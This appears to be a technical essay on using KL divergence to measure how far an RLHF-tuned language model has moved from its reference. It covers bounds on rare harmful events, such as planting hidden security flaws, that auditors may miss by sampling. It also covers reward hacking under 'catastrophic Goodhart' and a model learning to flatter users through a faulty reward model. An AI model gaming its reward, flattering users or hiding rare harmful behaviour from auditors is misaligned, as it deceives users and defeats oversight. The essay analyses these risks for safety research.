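Lowering a model's sampling temperature from 1 to 0.9 can shift its output distribution by about 3 nats, although few users would call the result a different model. A change can therefore be easy to detect but matter very little. But a model can develop a harmful behaviour at a KL value of only 0.1 nats, and a batch of 50 completions would more often than not contain no example of it.

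### Nats that go on style

To see where D comes from, sort the completions by some feature, such as the opening phrase. The chain rule for KL divergence splits D into two parts:

D = KL between the two models' distributions of the feature + average KL between the rest of their answers, given the feature.

The average is over the tuned model's completions, and neither part can be negative. Suppose the tuned model opens every answer with "Certainly!", the reference does so once in 1,000 answers, and both continue in the same way after that word. The second part is then zero, and the opening word alone makes D equal to ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. An observer who looks only for that word can identify the tuned model from one completion, and will mistake the reference for it once in 1,000 times.

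A change in tone can add as much KL in smaller steps, even if no fact or recommendation changes. Suppose an answer has 20 places where either a contraction or the full form would fit. The reference uses each half the time, while the tuned model is more formal and uses the full form 90 per cent of the time. Each place adds 0.37 nats, or 7.4 nats per answer if the choices are independent. An observer who labels a single answer "tuned" when it has 15 or more full forms will mislabel 2 per cent of the reference's answers and 1 per cent of the tuned model's.

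The tuned Qwen model that Harris and colleagues' auditor recognised from a single story is a documented case of something similar, since it was rewarded only for length. But longer stories also contain more plot, so the change wasn't purely stylistic. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* separates style from substance better. In Llama 2-Chat's text, the tokens that ranked lowest under the pretrained model were mostly stylistic.

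An opening phrase can also decide the substance of an answer. Qi and colleagues showed this by forcing the pretrained Llama model to begin with a refusal. If tuning changed only the opening, then by the chain rule all of the KL would come from those first tokens, but the user would get a refusal instead of help.

KL depends only on probabilities, not on how important a change is, so replacing "Hello" with "Hi" adds as much as replacing 5 milligrams with 50 if the probabilities change by the same amounts. This is one reason Gao and colleagues warn against comparing training methods by KL. They still found it useful within a single method, where the gold scores followed smooth curves and peaked at consistent KL values.

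### The most that one event can change

Now take an event that an auditor cares about, such as an answer that puts a hidden security flaw into a program. Let q be its probability under the reference and p its probability under the tuned model, both averaged over prompts. Apply the chain rule with the event as the feature, so that its only values are yes and no. The second part cannot be negative, which leaves

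p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ D.

This is the data-processing inequality for a yes-or-no question. When p is above q, the left side grows with p, so D sets a maximum for p.

| Probability under the reference | Maximum at D = 0.1 | Maximum at D = 1 | Maximum at D = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 36% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 22% | 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 9.5% | 76% |
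| 1 in a billion | 0.7% | 5.9% | 52% |

If the reference produces an event about once in a million answers, a tuned model with a KL divergence of only 0.1 nats from it could produce that event 12,000 times in the same number of answers. An auditor who knew what to look for would need about 250 random completions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, compared with 55 to detect a normal tilt with the same KL divergence.

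An event's rarity under the reference does little to limit how probable it can become under the tuned model. If the event has probability q under the reference, its probability under the tuned model is at most (D + ln 2)/ln(1/q), where D is the KL value in nats. Making the event a thousand times rarer under the reference adds only 6.9 to the denominator.

Removing a behaviour requires an even smaller D than adding one. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a model that must never curse. The ideal policy assigns no probability to answers with curse words and keeps the reference's relative probabilities for the rest. If the reference curses in 1 per cent of its answers, D is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. An observer would need 299 clean answers in a row before the chance of the reference producing such a run falls below 5 per cent.

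The figures in the table are the maxima that each KL value permits, not predictions. Tuning would reach one only if it changed just the event's probability, leaving the relative probabilities of all other answers as they were. Changes in tone or length use some of the nats, leaving fewer for changing the event's probability.

An event also has to occur during training before reinforcement learning can reward it. An event with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each episode would have had a 77 per cent chance of never occurring in InstructGPT's 256,000 training episodes. This is a reason to expect values well below the maximum, but it doesn't guarantee them, because the event could still become more common as a side effect of rewards for something else.

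The maximum probability can be much higher on particular prompts. An average of 0.1 nats could be 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and zero on the others, and on those prompts the probability of the one-in-a-million event could reach 76 per cent. Gao and colleagues remark that small, well-targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially, and the table shows how large those alterations could be.

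In some macroeconomic models, people distrust their forecasts and guard against alternatives that their limited data can't rule out. Hansen et al. measure how hard these alternatives are to detect with the detection error probability, the average of the two error rates in a likelihood-ratio test, and propose setting it to "a reasonable number". Barillas, Hansen and Sargent (2009), in *Doubts or Variability?*, calibrate people's doubts in the same way. A QuantEcon lecture of the same name, which draws on their paper, uses 10 per cent for moderate fears. For normal log ratios the error is Φ(−√(D/2)), where D is the KL divergence over the whole data record, so 10 per cent corresponds to 3.3 nats. A tuned model at 10 nats has an error of 1.3 per cent from one completion, so by this standard it is fairly easy to tell from its reference. (An upper bound from Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003),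 in *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, gives 4 per cent.) Shifts that are hard to detect can still have large effects. With QuantEcon's settings, a pessimistic shift with a 3 per cent error over 235 quarters of data, or about 7 nats, leaves consumption roughly a quarter lower after 60 years in the random-walk model.

### Rewards with heavy tails

The limit on p restricts how often an event happens. The event's effect on an average also depends on how extreme it is, so a small D may not limit that effect at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the reward model's score as the sum of an answer's true quality and an error, and ask whether keeping D small ensures that a higher score means better answers.

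How much the average score can rise at a given KL value depends on the upper tail of the reference's scores. If that tail is heavy, meaning it falls off more slowly than any exponential, then for any average score and any positive KL value, some policy has a higher average score and a smaller KL value. When the heavy tail comes from error in the score and quality is light-tailed, the average quality of such a policy can be no higher than the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

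The proof constructs the policy by choosing a high score t and raising the total probability of all answers scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. Because these answers score more than t, the average score rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(1/p), where p is the reference's chance of scoring above t. With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

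For example, suppose the reference's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, for t of at least 1. With c = 10 and t = 1,000, the policy produces extreme answers 1 per cent of the time. Its average score rises by about 15, or 17 standard deviations, at a D of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the average rises by the same amount, but only one answer in 100,000 is extreme and D is 0.0003 nats. If the scores had been normal, 0.15 nats could have raised the average by at most 0.55 standard deviations. An observer sampling at random needs about 300 completions from the first policy, and about 300,000 from the second, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one extreme answer.

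The theorem shows that such policies exist but does not show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary penalty, the score and D would be more likely to both keep growing, which could still improve quality. They are more pessimistic about holding D at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues' controller does. A policy at its KL limit can still raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can free up KL for them by giving up quality elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues expect this to leave little or no improvement in quality, although they base this on a toy model, not a proof.

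A reward with an upper limit prevents the problem, and clipping the scores can impose that limit. But clipping can introduce its own error when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. If its reward stops changing beyond some level of profit or loss, the reward doesn't distinguish the largest gains and losses from smaller ones past that level.

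Two current reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B, were tested for heavy tails. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers by Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

Since ordinary sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for high-scoring strings with a method designed for jailbreaking. The best string scored 2.24, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340, or about −10 nats for each of its 133 tokens. A policy that wrote this string 1 per cent of the time and otherwise matched Llama would have a D of 13.35 nats, but its average score would be only about 0.026 higher. (The published subtraction comes to 0.019. The published result fits if Llama's own average was −0.33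 rather than 0.33, and the gain is tiny in both cases.) A policy that gave only the top-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's answers would have the same D and gain far more.

As in the earlier example of a model that changes one completion in a hundred, an observer would need about 300 completions for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the string.

The tests suggest that two fairly small reward models have light-tailed total scores, but they can't rule out heavy tails, because the search covered very few of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A light-tailed total score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the error is light-tailed.

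### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues' favourable result requires the error to be both light-tailed and independent of quality. Under those conditions, weakening the KL penalty raises average quality without limit, provided that quality has no upper limit.

Independence between quality and error helps because the exponential tilt weights each answer by exp((quality + error)/β), which equals exp(quality/β) times exp(error/β). The first factor changes quality exactly as a perfect reward model would, and the second adds KL without improving quality. If quality and error are normal with the same standard deviation, half of the gain in score is a gain in quality, and D is twice what the same improvement would need with a perfect reward model. Gao and colleagues derive the same share for selection on a noisy score, where it equals the variance of quality divided by the sum of the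 two variances.

Under those assumptions, true quality cannot fall as the score rises. The gold score fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so at least one assumption must have been false. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality were not independent, although they also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavy tails.

One of their examples shows how little the error has to depend on quality to limit the gains from selection. Quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average quality, and zero for all others. The average error is zero at every level of quality. But nearly all the very high scores belong to near-average answers with large positive errors, so even the strictest selection can't raise average quality by more than about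 one standard deviation. Real reward models may fail similarly if answers that exploit an error also tend to be worse in other respects.

### What the penalty still protects

Korbak and colleagues argue for the KL penalty on the grounds that, without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the best-scoring answer to each prompt, or on several answers if they tie. This "distribution collapse" would happen even with a flawless reward model. In practice it appears as less fluent and more repetitive text, and they cite examples from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

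With the KL penalty, the ideal policy is the exponential tilt, which they read as a Bayesian update of the reference. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, and every answer the reference could write remains possible. They argue that this variety matters even to a user who wants a single answer, because a full distribution can indicate how uncertain the model is, and some methods improve accuracy by comparing several sampled answers.

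The penalty is also larger for exploits that are less probable under the reference, so it is very effective against meaningless text like the string that Kwa and colleagues found. With β = 0.02 on Starling's reward scale, that string would have a probability below e⁻¹²⁰⁰ under the exact optimum. It could become common only if β were below about 0.002.

The KL penalty is much less effective against a bad habit that the reference already has. Suppose 1 per cent of the reference's answers are flattering, and the reward model wrongly scores them 0.2 higher than the rest, equivalent to a 55 per cent preference rate in pairwise comparisons. At β = 0.02, the exact optimum flatters the user more than 99 per cent of the time, at a D of only about 4.6 nats. The text would remain fluent and, apart from the flattery, could be as varied as before.

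This failure fits easily within the Bayesian reading. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the right one. If the reward model is faulty, even a perfect update on the evidence it supplies gives the wrong target. They acknowledge that a policy can exploit weaknesses in reward models, and that their view offers little help in choosing β.

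They also cite empirical evidence that reinforcement learning without the penalty degenerates, whereas Generative Distributional Control, which minimises a divergence from a target distribution without reinforcement learning, performs about as well as RLHF. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimises a divergence, not because it maximises reward.

Many reasoning models have since been trained without a KL penalty and still produce usable text, so the first half of that argument looks too strong. Those runs don't contradict the mathematics of collapse, because they use checkable rewards and stop well short of the theoretical optimum. Gao and colleagues also found evidence against the explicit penalty, which raised the proxy score at a given D without measurably raising the gold score.

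PPO's limit on each update indirectly slowed the growth of D even in Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs. They could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. Their finding may depend on the training settings, but it suggests that how a policy moves away from its reference can matter as much as how far it moves.
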